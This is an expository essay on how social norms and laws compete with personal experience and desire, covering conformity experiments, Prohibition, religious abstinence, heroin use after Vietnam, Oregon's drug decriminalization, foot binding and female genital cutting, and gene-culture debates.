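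People in Asch's experiments contradicted what they saw to agree with a group, even though other studies found that people make too little use of advice. The difference is that Asch's participants had to answer aloud. When he let participants write their answers privately, they conformed much less. Many of those who had agreed aloud apparently knew that the group was wrong and didn't want to stand out.

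Researchers use this difference to separate compliance, which is agreeing in public, from acceptance, which is changing one's mind. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (2018) notes that the usual method compares one group that answers publicly with another that answers privately, and the groups may differ by chance. Testing the same people both ways would be more sensitive. Paying participants for correct answers doesn't separate compliance from acceptance cleanly either. A participant who drops a wrong answer to earn a bonus probably never believed it, but one who keeps it may be either convinced or very reluctant to disagree.

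*Neural substrates of norm compliance in perceptual decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which 59 players judged moving dots and could see what others had answered. When players were free to use these answers as information, their accuracy rose by 4.7%. When the experimenters introduced a norm of matching the others' answers, the improvement disappeared because players now followed the others' mistakes as well.

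### Why the laboratory favors personal experience

Most of the experiments in which people discount others share features that make personal experience look stronger than it usually is.

Feedback in a bandit task comes within seconds, and a player may get a hundred results in an hour. Many norms concern behavior whose consequences appear late or rarely. Suppose a habit causes serious harm once in every 1,000 occasions. Someone who has done it 100 times has about a 90% chance of having seen no such harm, and may reasonably feel that the warnings are exaggerated. A community that remembers thousands of cases has probably seen it. Personal experience is a poor guide in such situations, and people who rely on it may learn of the danger only after they have been harmed.

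The stakes are also low. Participants in the experiments by Morgan and colleagues could earn a bonus of at most £5, and several said they enjoyed trying the task themselves. A wrong answer cost them only pennies, so they could follow their curiosity with little to lose. Morin and colleagues report that paying people for accuracy makes them take more advice, though still not enough.

Perhaps most importantly, nobody punishes a player for ignoring the group. The experiments by Asch and his successors suggest that even mild disapproval from strangers can do a lot to make people go along with a group. Outside the laboratory, a person who trusts their own experience over local custom may also face angry relatives, or neighbors who expect them to conform.

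None of this means that discounting happens only in the laboratory. Some of the advice experiments closely resemble ordinary life, since people often have to estimate a price or update a forecast after hearing a colleague's opinion. Morin and colleagues also see signs of discounting in people who refuse vaccines or resist propaganda. But the adviser in the advice experiments is usually an anonymous adult with no special knowledge. Children probably give a parent's warning far more weight than the 0.2 to 0.4 that such a person's guess receives, especially if ten-year-olds already give other people's estimates as much weight as their own.

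## Laws against alcohol and drugs

In most laboratory tasks, people lose little by ignoring others, but people who break a drug law can go to prison. Drug laws are still a hard test of social influence, because a drug is rewarding within minutes, even to someone who dislikes its taste, while the punishment may come months later or never.

A formula that psychologists often use for delayed outcomes shows the difficulty:

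perceived cost = chance of being caught × penalty ÷ (1 + *k* × delay)

Here *k* measures how steeply a person discounts the future. Suppose a drink is worth $10 more to someone than it costs, the fine is $1,000 and the police catch one drinker in 200. The average fine is then $5 per drink. If the fine comes three months later and *k* is one third per month, that $5 feels like $2.50. The person drinks because this is less than the $10 gain.

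By contrast, someone who has internalized a norm against drinking feels guilty as soon as they drink, whether or not they are caught. Even mild guilt can therefore deter a person more than a heavy fine.

### Supporting a ban and keeping it

From January 1920 until December 1933, the US Constitution banned making, transporting and selling alcohol. People could still drink at home. Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, a reprint of a 2006 article by the historian Jack Blocker, points out that many supporters of the ban drank. They wanted to close the saloons where working men drank. Cookbooks and etiquette manuals suggest that middle-class women kept serving alcohol at home. Votes for Prohibition therefore overstate how many people had internalized a norm against drinking.

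### How much Americans drank during Prohibition

Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so researchers infer alcohol consumption from its effects. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) uses statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that consumption fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level at first, then rose to 60–70% of that level over the next several years. Consumption was about the same just after repeal as just before, which suggests that the ban was having little effect by the end.

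Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes, are the most common measure. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) reports an average of 7.3 deaths per 100,000 people during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. But the rate had been falling since 1908 and had almost reached its low point by 1919, before national Prohibition began. After adjusting for influences such as taxes and wartime restrictions, Dills and Miron estimate that national Prohibition reduced the rate by 10–20%. Some earlier researchers had credited it with cutting the rate by half.

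Cirrhosis usually takes years to develop, but the liver can partly recover when a person stops drinking. Deaths from cirrhosis may therefore fall soon after people cut down and rise long after they start again, so they could understate the rebound in drinking in the 1920s.

Arrests for drunkenness respond faster. Dills, Jacobson and Miron, in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, used police department figures collected by two campaign groups, one for Prohibition and one against it. Prohibition reduced arrests by roughly 20–30% in 1920–22 but had no clear effect in 1923–25, the last years in the data. However, arrests also depend on the police. Stricter policing would make drunkenness look more common than it was, while officers who wanted to prove that Prohibition was working could make it look rarer.

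Both studies are right not to attribute most of the decline before 1920 to national Prohibition, but state laws may have caused some of it, because 31 states had their own bans by 1918. Dills and Miron found that these bans had little effect on cirrhosis, perhaps because many were weak. Alabama, for example, let each citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days. However, *Did Early Twentieth-Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?* (Law and Marks, 2020) used better information on when states began enforcing their bans and which counties were already dry, and found that the bans significantly reduced deaths. Growing disapproval of alcohol may also have both lowered drinking and helped to pass the laws, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

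Some historians and economists think Prohibition worked better than its reputation suggests. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Philip Cook Guest-Blogging on Alcohol Control Policy* (2009), the economist Philip Cook argues that drinking fell substantially, especially in the working class. He thinks reporters missed this because they focused on rich people with hip flasks, but he concedes there was no natural control group.

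Blocker points to the years after repeal, when tax records allow better estimates. Americans then drank 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol per person a year, less than half the level before Prohibition, and consumption didn't pass its old peak until the early 1970s. He thinks Prohibition taught part of a generation to live without alcohol. The Depression could instead explain the low consumption of the 1930s, but not that of the 1950s, when it was still only about 2 gallons.

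*The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) is at the skeptical extreme. It concludes that Prohibition had a modest effect and may even have increased drinking, perhaps because the ban made alcohol more tempting. An increase seems unlikely in the early years, since arrests fell and Miron himself found, with Zwiebel, a steep drop in drinking. In the later years, the effect could have been anything from almost nothing to a reduction of about a third.

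### Infant deaths after repeal

After federal Prohibition ended in 1933, states and counties could choose whether to keep banning alcohol, which gave researchers the comparison groups that Prohibition had lacked. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2021) found that infant mortality rose by 4.0% in counties that allowed alcohol and by 4.7% in dry counties next to them. These increases imply about 27,000 extra infant deaths in the 1930s.

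A county might have voted to allow alcohol because of some other change that also affected babies. That is less likely to explain the increase in neighboring dry counties, which hadn't voted for alcohol but whose residents could drive across the county line to get it. The most plausible cause is drinking during pregnancy, which few people knew was dangerous. But Jacks and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of their study (2017) that there are no records of how much the mothers drank, and that fathers' drinking could also have harmed infants through violence or lost wages.

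*Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) found that repeal probably also greatly reduced accidental poisonings, but not by enough to offset the infant deaths. As with fasting in pregnancy, much of the harm fell on children who had no choice, and it may have lasted. *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues) reports that people born in wet states in the 1930s had 3.3% higher mortality between 1990 and 2004 than people born in dry ones.

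### Abstinence as a religious norm

Islam forbids alcohol, and people in most Muslim-majority countries drink very little. The World Health Organization estimated that adults worldwide drank an average of 5.5 liters of pure alcohol in 2019. In the organization's Eastern Mediterranean region, which runs from Morocco to Pakistan, the average was well under one liter. The true figure may be higher, because much of the alcohol there is homemade or smuggled and people may hide their drinking from interviewers, but even twice the estimate would be less than half the world average.

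Several of these countries also ban alcohol, so their figures don't show whether people abstain because of the norm or the law. Britain provides a better test because alcohol is legal and cheap there. In the 2004 Health Survey for England, about nine in ten men of Pakistani origin and nearly all men of Bangladeshi origin said they didn't drink, compared with about one in twelve men in general. The survey grouped people by ethnic origin, so it still counted men who had started drinking and left the faith. This removes one kind of self-selection, but some men may still have lied about drinking, particularly with relatives in the room.

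The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints also forbids alcohol, and asks members whether they abstain before admitting them to its temples. A member who drinks therefore has a reason to lie, or may stop identifying with the church and no longer be counted as a member. Alcohol sales figures avoid both problems. In Utah, where the church is based, sales per person are the lowest of any state and a little over half the national average, even though many residents aren't members. Utah also has unusually strict alcohol laws, so the church's norm doesn't explain all of the difference.

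Religious norms can evidently keep most of a community from drinking, even without a legal ban. But many lifelong abstainers have never tried alcohol, so the norm hasn't had to override a learned enjoyment of it, as with a lifelong food taboo. People who have learned to enjoy a drug are a harder test.

### Heroin in Vietnam and at home

In the 1970s, the sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues interviewed about 900 army enlisted men who had come home from Vietnam in September 1971, including an extra sample of men who had tested positive for drugs when they left. Heroin was cheap and very pure in Vietnam, and American soldiers usually smoked it. Among the returning men in general, nearly half had tried heroin or opium there, and about one in five had been addicted.

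Most of the addicted men recovered after they got home. Only about 5% of them became addicted again within a year, and about 12% within three years. Lying probably doesn't explain these low rates, because the researchers also took urine samples, and nearly all the men with a record of drug use in the army admitted it.

About half of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam used heroin again at home, so they could still find it and hadn't lost interest in it, but most of them didn't go back to regular use. This is strong evidence that a learned reward doesn't control behavior equally in every setting. It is harder to say which part of the setting mattered, because the risk of arrest was only one of many differences. At home, heroin was also more expensive, the war was over, the men had jobs, and their families disapproved of the drug.

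The soldiers' recovery surprised doctors because most of the addicts they treated in the United States relapsed. But those patients had sought out a rare and illegal drug, and many had failed to stop without help. The soldiers were much more like ordinary young men. Self-selection therefore explains some of the difference in relapse rates, and the soldiers' recovery doesn't mean that a change of surroundings would cure most addicts.

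The army's rule had an advantage over most drug laws because its penalty was almost certain and came within days. From the summer of 1971, soldiers had to pass a urine test before they could fly home, and those who failed had to stay for treatment. Many users stopped in time to pass, although they were still in Vietnam, where heroin was cheap.

### Oregon's experiment

Oregon tried the opposite approach. From February 2021, a person caught with a small amount of heroin, methamphetamine or another hard drug faced only a $100 fine, which they could avoid by phoning for a health screening. Few people phoned. Overdose deaths rose steeply, the public turned against the law, and the legislature made possession a crime again from September 2024.

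Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, reached the western states late and spread quickly through Oregon's drug supply in the first half of 2021, around the time decriminalization took effect. This overlap made it easy to blame the law for deaths caused by fentanyl. The economist Noah Spencer estimated in 2023 that decriminalization had caused 182 additional deaths in its first year. Spruha Joshi and colleagues compared Oregon with a weighted mix of other states and found no clear effect. In 2024 Michael Zoorob and colleagues used police laboratory records to measure how common fentanyl was in each state's drug supply. After adjusting for fentanyl's spread, they no longer found a link between decriminalization and deaths.

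Decriminalization therefore probably caused few of the extra deaths, if any. But deaths are a poor measure of how many people take drugs, because fentanyl makes each use more dangerous. Oregon also kept its laws against selling drugs, so decriminalization did little to make drugs cheaper or easier to find. Prohibition did almost the reverse, closing all 1,300 breweries that made full-strength beer without punishing people for drinking.

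### What laws change, and whether norms help

Laws can lower drug use, mainly by making drugs expensive and hard to get. Cook estimates that Prohibition raised the price of alcohol three- to sixfold. Many people wouldn't pay the new price but still wanted to drink, as was clear in dry counties when neighboring counties began selling alcohol again. Prohibition reduced drinking much more than it reduced the desire to drink. It probably improved health overall.

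Many people also believe that such laws have more effect where a norm already supports them. In Cato Unbound's *Taxation and Specific Prohibition* (2008), the drug policy researcher Mark Kleiman opposes banning alcohol in the United States because so few people would comply. But he says he would be inclined to keep a ban in a country where drinking wasn't yet established.

Whether this is true depends partly on what "more" means. Jacks and colleagues assume that people drink if they are willing to pay the going price. The table applies this assumption to three imaginary towns where a ban raises the price of a drink from $1 to $4. The most people will pay for a drink varies around each town's typical amount with a standard deviation of $2. In the third town, the typical person would drink only if someone paid them 50 cents.

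| Typical amount people will pay | Drinkers per 1,000 adults at $1 | Drinkers per 1,000 adults at $4 | Proportion who stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.50 | 988 | 773 | 22% |
| $2.50 | 773 | 227 | 71% |
| −$0.50 | 227 | 12 | 95% |

The ban stops the largest share of drinkers in the town that likes alcohol least. But that town had few drinkers to begin with, so the ban stops the largest number of people in the middle town.

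Direct evidence is scarce. García-Jimeno (2011), in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, compared American cities, estimating residents' attitudes to alcohol from their religion, ethnicity and age. After prohibition began, drunkenness arrests changed by similar amounts in cities that favored it and cities that didn't. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because cities that favored prohibition increased their police spending faster at first. They may therefore have arrested a larger share of people who were drunk, which would hide a larger fall in drinking.

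The regional evidence is mixed. Cook cites a survey from the 1920s in which social workers reported that most of the South and West had become quite dry. Arrests fell in western cities, from 22.5 per 1,000 people in the 1910s to 13.9 in the 1920s, but hardly changed in southern cities. Much of the South had adopted local or state bans before 1920, so comparing the two decades may miss their effect.

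There is better evidence that a supportive norm makes a ban less harmful and helps it last. Homicide rates rose more in cities where Prohibition was unpopular. In the published version of the study, García-Jimeno (2016) attributes a 15% increase in homicides to enforcement. As people learned about this harm, local enforcement eased and the alcohol market recovered to 60% of its earlier size. Between the referendums held before and after Prohibition, the vote against it rose by about 30 percentage points in the Northeast but only 10 in the South. The failure of early bans on foot binding in China also suggests that a ban is less likely to work when most families still want what it forbids. But the claim that a supportive norm makes a ban reduce drug use more is only plausible.

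## Harmful customs that last for centuries and then collapse

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, despite the pain it caused, and then gave up the custom within a generation or two. Whatever kept foot binding going must also have allowed it to end quickly. Each family may have followed the custom because the others did, or binding may have kept girls at work that later lost its value.

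### Who decided and who paid

A mother usually began binding her daughter's feet when the girl was between five and eight. She bent the four smaller toes under the foot and wrapped it tightly in a long cloth. In the most severe form, she also forced the toes toward the heel until the arch broke, which took years. Bossen and Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, estimate that nearly 200 million women had bound feet in the nineteenth century alone, though they admit this is partly guesswork.

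In *Economic correlates of footbinding*, Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018) report that 24% of the women with bound feet in their surveys remembered an infection. These women had all lived to old age, so the surveys can't show how many girls died. *A Pilot Study on Gait Kinematics of Old Women with Bound Feet* notes that women with bound feet have trouble walking, squatting and getting up from a chair.

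Girls had little say in whether their feet were bound. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (Brown, Bossen, Gates and colleagues, 2012) reports that when women in Sichuan were asked how they had felt about it at the time, 44% said they had resisted, 20% said they had agreed, and the rest didn't know. One woman fought her mother from age six until fifteen, when her mother gave up. Her father was so angry about the binding that he beat her mother.

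Unlike adults who fast, who override their own hunger, these mothers used force to override their daughters' aversion to pain. They loved their daughters, so their reasons for doing this need explaining.

### Binding as a convention

Many mothers said that nobody would marry a girl with big feet. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) argues that this belief made footbinding a convention, a practice each person keeps up because enough others do. Driving on the left in Pakistan is a simple example. A religious party there once told the pious to drive on the right, but withdrew the order two weeks later, after several serious accidents.

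Suppose binding a daughter's feet costs a family 2, counting her pain and the work she can no longer do. If they don't bind her feet, some families will refuse her as a bride:

loss from not binding = 5 × share of families that insist on bound feet

When every family insists on binding, not binding does 5 units of harm and binding does only 2, so even parents who hate the custom follow it. They stop only when fewer than 40% of families insist, because the harm of not binding (5 × the share of families that insist) is then less than 2. Below that share the custom collapses, and above it the custom spreads until everyone follows it again.

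Missionaries founded the first society against foot binding in 1874. Its members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, a pledge modeled on the American one to give up alcohol. The promise about sons gave the unbound daughters someone to marry. Even a small group can protect its daughters this way if its members mostly marry each other. If three quarters of a girl's possible husbands come from pledged families, only 25% of her possible husbands' families insist on bound feet. The penalty for not binding is then 1.25, less than the penalty of 2 for binding.

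Teaching people about the harm also helps, because fewer families then have to change before the rest follow. If parents come to rate the harm of binding at 3, they will stop once fewer than 60% of families insist on it. But as long as everyone insists, the harm of not binding is still 5, so parents go on binding despite what they have learned. Mackie therefore advises reformers to judge their progress by people's attitudes, because behavior may not change until the convention collapses.

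He also distinguishes the smallest group that would benefit from giving up binding together from the tipping point, after which everyone else follows. The two differ if bound feet become a bigger advantage as they get rarer. Suppose this advantage is worth 1 × the share of families that have given up binding. When 60% have given up, their daughters lose 5 × 0.4 = 2, so they are no worse off than when everyone bound. But the other families don't follow until 75% have given up, when the two choices cost the same:

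5 × (1 − 0.75) = 2 − 0.75

When between 60% and 75% of families have pledged, a pledged family would gain by breaking its promise. Mackie writes that this temptation disappears once the group is large enough to benefit, but in his diagram it lasts until the tipping point. It was therefore important that the pledge was public, because a family that broke it would be disgraced.

### Failed bans and a sudden end

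China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish foot binding in 1665 and again in 1847. Both bans failed, as the convention account would predict, since a family that obeyed would still have had trouble finding a husband for its daughter. The pledge societies came later, and one founded in Shanghai in 1897 grew to 300,000 members.

Mackie reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to none in 1919. These figures must describe girls growing up around those dates, because many women with bound feet in 1899 would still have been alive in 1919.

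The speed of the collapse fits the convention account, but is weaker evidence that the societies caused it. Their 300,000 members were less than 0.1% of China's population of about 450 million. Mackie replies that a change in one town could still spread to the next, because marriage markets are local and overlap. But he acknowledges that the rural women whom the anthropologist Hill Gates interviewed almost never remembered any campaign against binding. Anything else that reached the villages quickly, such as cheap factory cloth, could also have ended the custom quickly.

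### Whether binding kept girls at work

Bossen and Gates think cheap factory goods did end footbinding. They quote an eighty-year-old woman from Shaanxi whose mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field when she was seven, hit her when she cried, and made her walk home. Her mother then sat her down to spin thread, and she was soon spinning for other people in return for money or steamed bread. On this account, binding kept young girls sitting at work that earned money for their families, and it lost its purpose when factory yarn became cheaper than theirs.

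The woman's mother had also told her that nobody would want a girl with big feet. Her story therefore fits both accounts, and so does the history of Tinghsien, now called Ding county. In a review of the book, Jiao reports that Bossen and Gates attribute the end of binding there to industrialization. She finds their evidence on textiles convincing, but points out that they didn't test the effect of marriage, so they can't say which mattered more.

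Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips analyzed surveys of more than 7,000 women, mostly from villages, adjusting for birth year, county, family wealth and several other differences. The odds of having had bound feet were about 1.6 times as high for girls who did handwork for sale, wages or barter as for other girls. Outside Sichuan, this result became uncertain when the researchers resampled the data to check it. The odds were about six times as high for girls whose mothers had bound feet. Such mothers may have believed in the custom more strongly, but they also knew how to bind feet.

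About two thirds of the women asked had heard of a ban on foot-binding when they were girls, and they were just as likely to have had bound feet as the women who had not. This suggests the bans had little effect in the villages, although what a girl had heard is only a rough guide to what her parents knew.

Girls with bound feet didn't spin more cotton per day than other girls. This result doesn't fit the labor account well, since we might expect girls to spin more if binding kept them at the wheel. But the analysis included only 137 women, and binding might have made girls start work younger without making them produce more each day.

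The anthropologist John Shepherd rejects the labor account. *Bound for better things?* (Cheung, 2019), a review of his book, describes his evidence from Taiwan. Women with bound feet could work more easily in dry fields than in flooded ones, so binding should have been more common where farmers grew dry crops, but it wasn't. Shepherd thinks families bound their daughters' feet to keep their status and avoid ridicule. His evidence counts against a simple link between binding and farm work, but it is less relevant to spinning at home.

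### Whether binding helped girls marry

If unbound girls had trouble marrying, they should have made worse marriages than girls with bound feet. Brown, Bossen and colleagues tested this with surveys of 7,314 rural women. They compared the wealth of each woman's parents with that of her husband's family, using an index of whether the family owned land, a house and a draft animal. About 31% of the women had married into a wealthier family and 22% into a poorer one. In Sichuan, women with bound feet were more likely than unbound women to marry into a wealthier family, but this was not the case in the other regions.

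Nearly all the women had married, although only 66% of those married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. So the warning that nobody would marry an unbound girl was false, at least by then. Yet when asked why families bound girls' feet, about 36% of the women linked the practice to marriage. As with a lifelong food taboo, parents who believed the warning might never have found out it was false.

This is good evidence against a large marriage penalty in the last decades of foot binding, but weaker evidence about earlier times. The sample included only age groups in which most girls had bound feet, but many families had already given up the custom by then, and the convention account predicts that the penalty shrinks as more families abandon it. The index also leaves out much of what makes a marriage good, such as a kind mother-in-law.

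### Taiwan's girls and grown women

Taiwan's Japanese colonial government recorded foot-binding in its censuses. *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) reports that the share of women with bound feet fell from 68% in 1905 to 11% in 1920 among the Hoklo, the island's largest ethnic group.

This fall combines parents' decisions to leave girls' feet unbound with women's decisions to remove their own bindings, which was painful and only partly restored their ability to walk. From 1895, the government and local societies campaigned against binding in newspapers and schools. Parents seem to have changed first. By 1905, about 55% of girls aged 11 to 15 had bound feet, compared with 75 to 80% of women over 25, but fewer than 1% of the women who had ever had bound feet had unbound them. That share rose to 63% by 1915.

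Sugarcane farming grew rapidly during those ten years, and a field of cane needed five times as many days of women's work as a field of rice. Cheng and colleagues compared 197 townships to see whether this led women to unbind their feet. Farmers willing to try a new crop may also have been more willing to drop an old custom, so a simple comparison could mislead. The researchers therefore used the railways that sugar companies had built to carry cane. These encouraged farmers to grow cane but carried no passengers or other goods, so they were less likely to affect foot binding in other ways.

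By this method, a one-standard-deviation increase (about 11 percentage points) in the share of land used for cane raised the share of women who unbound their feet by 18.9 percentage points. A simple comparison gives about 8 points, and a version of the railway method that counts every township equally gives about 11. The size of the effect is uncertain, but these results are the best evidence that demand for women's work helped to end foot binding. They don't show that families had originally bound girls' feet to make them work.

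The comparison also can't show how much of the island-wide change was due to sugar. The government intensified its campaign in the 1910s and banned the binding of girls in 1915, though grown women could keep their bindings. The census that found 63% of women unbound was taken the same year, so some of them may have been responding to official pressure. The ban probably succeeded partly because many parents had already stopped binding, and a supportive norm may help a ban last, as it seems to have done with alcohol.

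Cheng and colleagues also found some support for the marriage motive. The Hakka, Taiwan's second-largest ethnic group, hardly ever bound their daughters' feet, and Hakka men often married Hoklo women. In 1905, 77.5% of Hoklo women had bound feet in districts where the Hakka were less than 1% of the population, compared with 34.6% in districts where the Hakka were over 40%. Parents may have seen less need to bind a daughter's feet if she might marry a Hakka man.

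The Hoklo might instead have copied their Hakka neighbors, in which case Hakka in the same village should have had more influence than Hakka in the next village. The estimated effects were similar. Cheng and colleagues take this as support for the marriage motive, because many people married into neighboring villages, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out copying.

Binding among the Hoklo was also much less common in villages that were more than about 6% Hakka, which looks like a tipping point. In the earlier example, a tipping point that low would mean that the harm from binding was 4.7, nearly as large as the full marriage penalty of 5. After twenty years of campaigns, parents may well have seen the harm as that great.

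The marriage and labor accounts can both be right. Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, found that foot-binding was more common where men had better chances of rising in society, and less common where losing women's labor cost more. Most plausibly, concern about marriage and status helped sustain the custom, while changes in women's work strongly affected when it ended in the countryside. The campaigns probably mattered more in the cities and in Taiwan.

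### Female genital cutting as a second test

Mackie predicted that pledge groups could also end female genital cutting, the removal of some or all of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. In infibulation, the most severe form, the cutter also closes most of the vaginal opening. The immediate dangers include bleeding, infection and death, and infibulation can later obstruct childbirth. As with foot binding, adults decide whether a girl undergoes the practice.

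UNICEF estimated in 2024 that more than 230 million living girls and women had undergone genital cutting, about 144 million of them in Africa and 80 million in Asia. That was 30 million more than its 2016 estimate, partly because of population growth. Progress varies widely. In Burkina Faso, the share of girls aged 15 to 19 who had undergone cutting fell from 82% to 39% over three decades, while in Somalia about 99% of women have undergone it.

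Some of Mackie's evidence fits a convention well. In a 1980 survey of 70 female university students in Somalia, 60% thought cutting should be abolished, but 66% planned to have it done to their daughters. In a village in northern Sudan, families switched from infibulation to a less severe form of cutting around 1969. Some infibulated women then remained single while their younger sisters and cousins married.

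People may also fail to learn about the harm from their own experience. In Sierra Leone, a researcher interviewed 50 women who had been sexually active before they were cut. All enjoyed sex less afterward, but none had connected this with the cutting until the researcher explained it. Women cut as young girls have no earlier experience to compare with.

If cutting were a simple convention, nearly all families in a community should do it or nearly none. Charles Efferson and colleagues tested this in a 2015 study of 45 communities in Sudan. Parents might lie about an illegal or disputed practice, so the researchers checked the feet of girls starting school for traces of the henna that families there apply when a girl is cut. Rates of cutting varied gradually from one community to another, and many communities had large numbers of families that cut and large numbers that did not.

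This is strong evidence against a single tipping point for a whole community, but weaker evidence against conventions held by smaller groups within it. If families marry mainly within their own clan, each clan could have its own tipping point and the community as a whole would still look mixed.

### Why differing families blur a tipping point

Mackie's simplest model treats all families as alike. In reality, some are horrified by cutting, while others would continue it even if it made no difference to a girl's marriage, because of their religion or because they think it makes her pure.

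Suppose again that an uncut daughter loses 5 × the share of families that insist on cutting, and that the families who insist are the ones who cut. In one community, every family sees the cost of cutting as 2. In another, the cost varies evenly from −2 to 8, where a negative cost means that the family wants cutting for its own sake. If a share *s* of families cut now, the share in the mixed community who will want to cut next is:

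next share = (5*s* + 2) ÷ 10

The share stops changing when *s* = 0.4. The table shows where each community ends up.

| Share cutting at the start | Every family's cost is 2 | Costs vary from −2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Stays at 100% | Falls to 40% |
| 50% | Rises to 100% | Falls to 40% |
| 30% | Falls to 0% | Rises to 40% |

The mixed community has no tipping point. A campaign that briefly reduced female genital cutting to 30% would fail, because some families would go back to it. If communities contain different mixes of families, rates of cutting will also vary gradually across communities, as they did in Sudan.

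Families in the mixed community still influence each other. If a campaign convinces every family that cutting is 1 unit worse than they thought, the share who cut eventually falls from 40% to 20%. Half of that fall comes directly from the campaign, and half comes from families responding to others who have stopped. So families in Sudan may still influence each other even though there is no sharp split there. But without a sharp split, reformers can't count on persuading a certain number of families and having all the others follow.

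### Trials of changing people's minds

If communities are already divided, reformers can use the disagreement. Sonja Vogt and colleagues did this in 2016 with feature-length films about a Sudanese family that argues over whether to cut its daughters. Some versions included arguments about health and values, some about marriage prospects, and one included both. The researchers randomly assigned people to watch one of these or a version without the arguments, then tested how quickly they linked uncut girls with good or bad words. The films with arguments improved attitudes toward uncut girls, and the version with both kinds of argument had the longest-lasting effect.

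In 2024 Mamadou Dioulde Balde and colleagues published a trial conducted in antenatal clinics in Guinea, Kenya and Somalia. At randomly chosen clinics, nurses and midwives learned how to discuss female genital cutting with pregnant women. Women at those clinics were less supportive of cutting than women at the other clinics.

Both trials measured attitudes rather than whether parents later had their daughters cut. This matters because most of the Somali students who wanted to abolish cutting lived among people who still expected it. A better test would follow the daughters until they were past the usual age for cutting.

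## Which patterns hold across the human cases

Female genital cutting persists in Somalia, while minor marriage disappeared from Taiwan once young people could refuse it. The table compares these cases with the others. It has separate columns for what people did, what they felt and the effect on health or genetic fitness, because different influences often prevailed in each.

| Case | What clashed | Act | Feeling | Health or fitness | How long it lasted | When enforcement was weak or ended |
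|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramadan fast | Norm and hunger | Most fast by day | Hunger eases a little, thirst doesn't | Little harm to healthy adults, some risk to unborn children | About 1,400 years | Most still fast |
| Minor marriage | Parents' custom and aversion | Couples married | Aversion often remained | Fewer births | Centuries | The young refused |
| Chili | Family food and pain | People eat it | Many enjoy the burn | Mostly harmless | Thousands of years | People crave it |
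| Kamikaze missions | Duty, shame, threats and the drive to survive | Most flew | Fear often remained | Death | Ten months | Ended with the war |
| Tibetan monks | Religion, parents and the sexual drive | Celibacy | Unknown | Probably lower for the monk, unclear for his parents | Centuries | Unknown |
| Small families | Copied values, costs and genetic fitness | Fewer births | Little conflict | Lower fitness | Under 200 years in most places | Needed little enforcement |
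| Asch's groups | Majority and eyesight | A third of answers conformed | Many privately disagreed | None | Minutes | Conformity fell in private |
| Strangers' estimates | Advice and own judgment | Own judgment mostly prevailed | Belief moved partway | None | Minutes | No enforcement |
| False advice in games | Advice and own rewards | Many followed the advice | Belief stayed biased | None | The whole experiment | No enforcement |
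| Prohibition | Law and liking for alcohol | Drinking fell, then partly recovered | Desire mostly remained | Probably better health | Under 14 years | Little immediate change |
| Muslim abstinence | Norm and possible pleasure | Most abstain | Many never tried alcohol | Probably better health | About 1,400 years | Most still abstain where alcohol is legal |
| Heroin after Vietnam | New setting and learned reward | Most avoided renewed addiction | Interest often remained | Better health | At least three years | Most stayed free of addiction after the army's test |
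| Foot binding | Mothers' custom and girls' pain | Girls' feet bound | Pain remained | Infection, trouble walking | About 1,000 years | Collapsed as expectations and work changed |
| Female genital cutting | Adults' custom and girls' pain | Nearly universal in some places | Pain, less enjoyment of sex for some | Infection, bleeding, sometimes death | Many centuries | Fell in some countries, not others |

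### How tightly genes constrain culture

The biologist E. O. Wilson wrote in 1978 that "the genes hold culture on a leash." He called the leash very long, but thought that values must eventually give way to their effects on the human gene pool. If so, customs that lower fitness should die out. Small families are the clearest challenge to this claim, but they have been common for only a few generations in most countries, and the process Wilson described might take hundreds. Because the claim has no time limit, it is almost impossible to refute.

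Lumsden and Wilson's *Précis of Genes, Mind, and Culture* (1982) gives a version that is easier to test. Genes bias how people develop, so they find some choices more natural than others, and these biases affect how common each custom is across societies. Even a weak bias can have a large effect. Suppose each of 101 villagers independently has a 55% chance of preferring custom A to custom B, and the village adopts whichever the majority prefers. About 84% of such villages will adopt A and the other 16% will adopt B, so a few societies with an "unnatural" custom don't refute the theory. We can't use the table to test it, because the table lists only conflicts. A fair test would also count the customs that suit people's innate preferences.

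*Does biology constrain culture* (Rogers, 1988) sets out the main argument that genes tightly constrain culture, which is that natural selection would remove a capacity for culture that lowered fitness. But as in Boyd and Richerson's models, the argument applies to the capacity as a whole, not to every custom it spreads.

The philosopher Holmes Rolston argues in *Genes and the Adapted Mind* (Metanexus) that selection favored people who could learn whatever their society taught, because cultures change too fast for genes to follow. He also accepts some innate dispositions, such as fear of snakes and avoidance of incest. The cases in the table fit this combination better than they fit tight genetic control of culture or no genetic influence at all.

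### Opposition, and who imposes it

*Evolution and Culture Turf Wars* lists the anthropologist William Durham's five kinds of relationship between genes and culture. In genetic mediation, innate traits affect which customs people prefer, as human color vision affects which colors languages name. In cultural mediation, a custom changes natural selection, as dairy farming did by favoring adults who could digest milk. In enhancement, culture promotes behavior that raises fitness. In neutrality, it makes no difference to fitness, and in opposition, it spreads behavior that lowers fitness.

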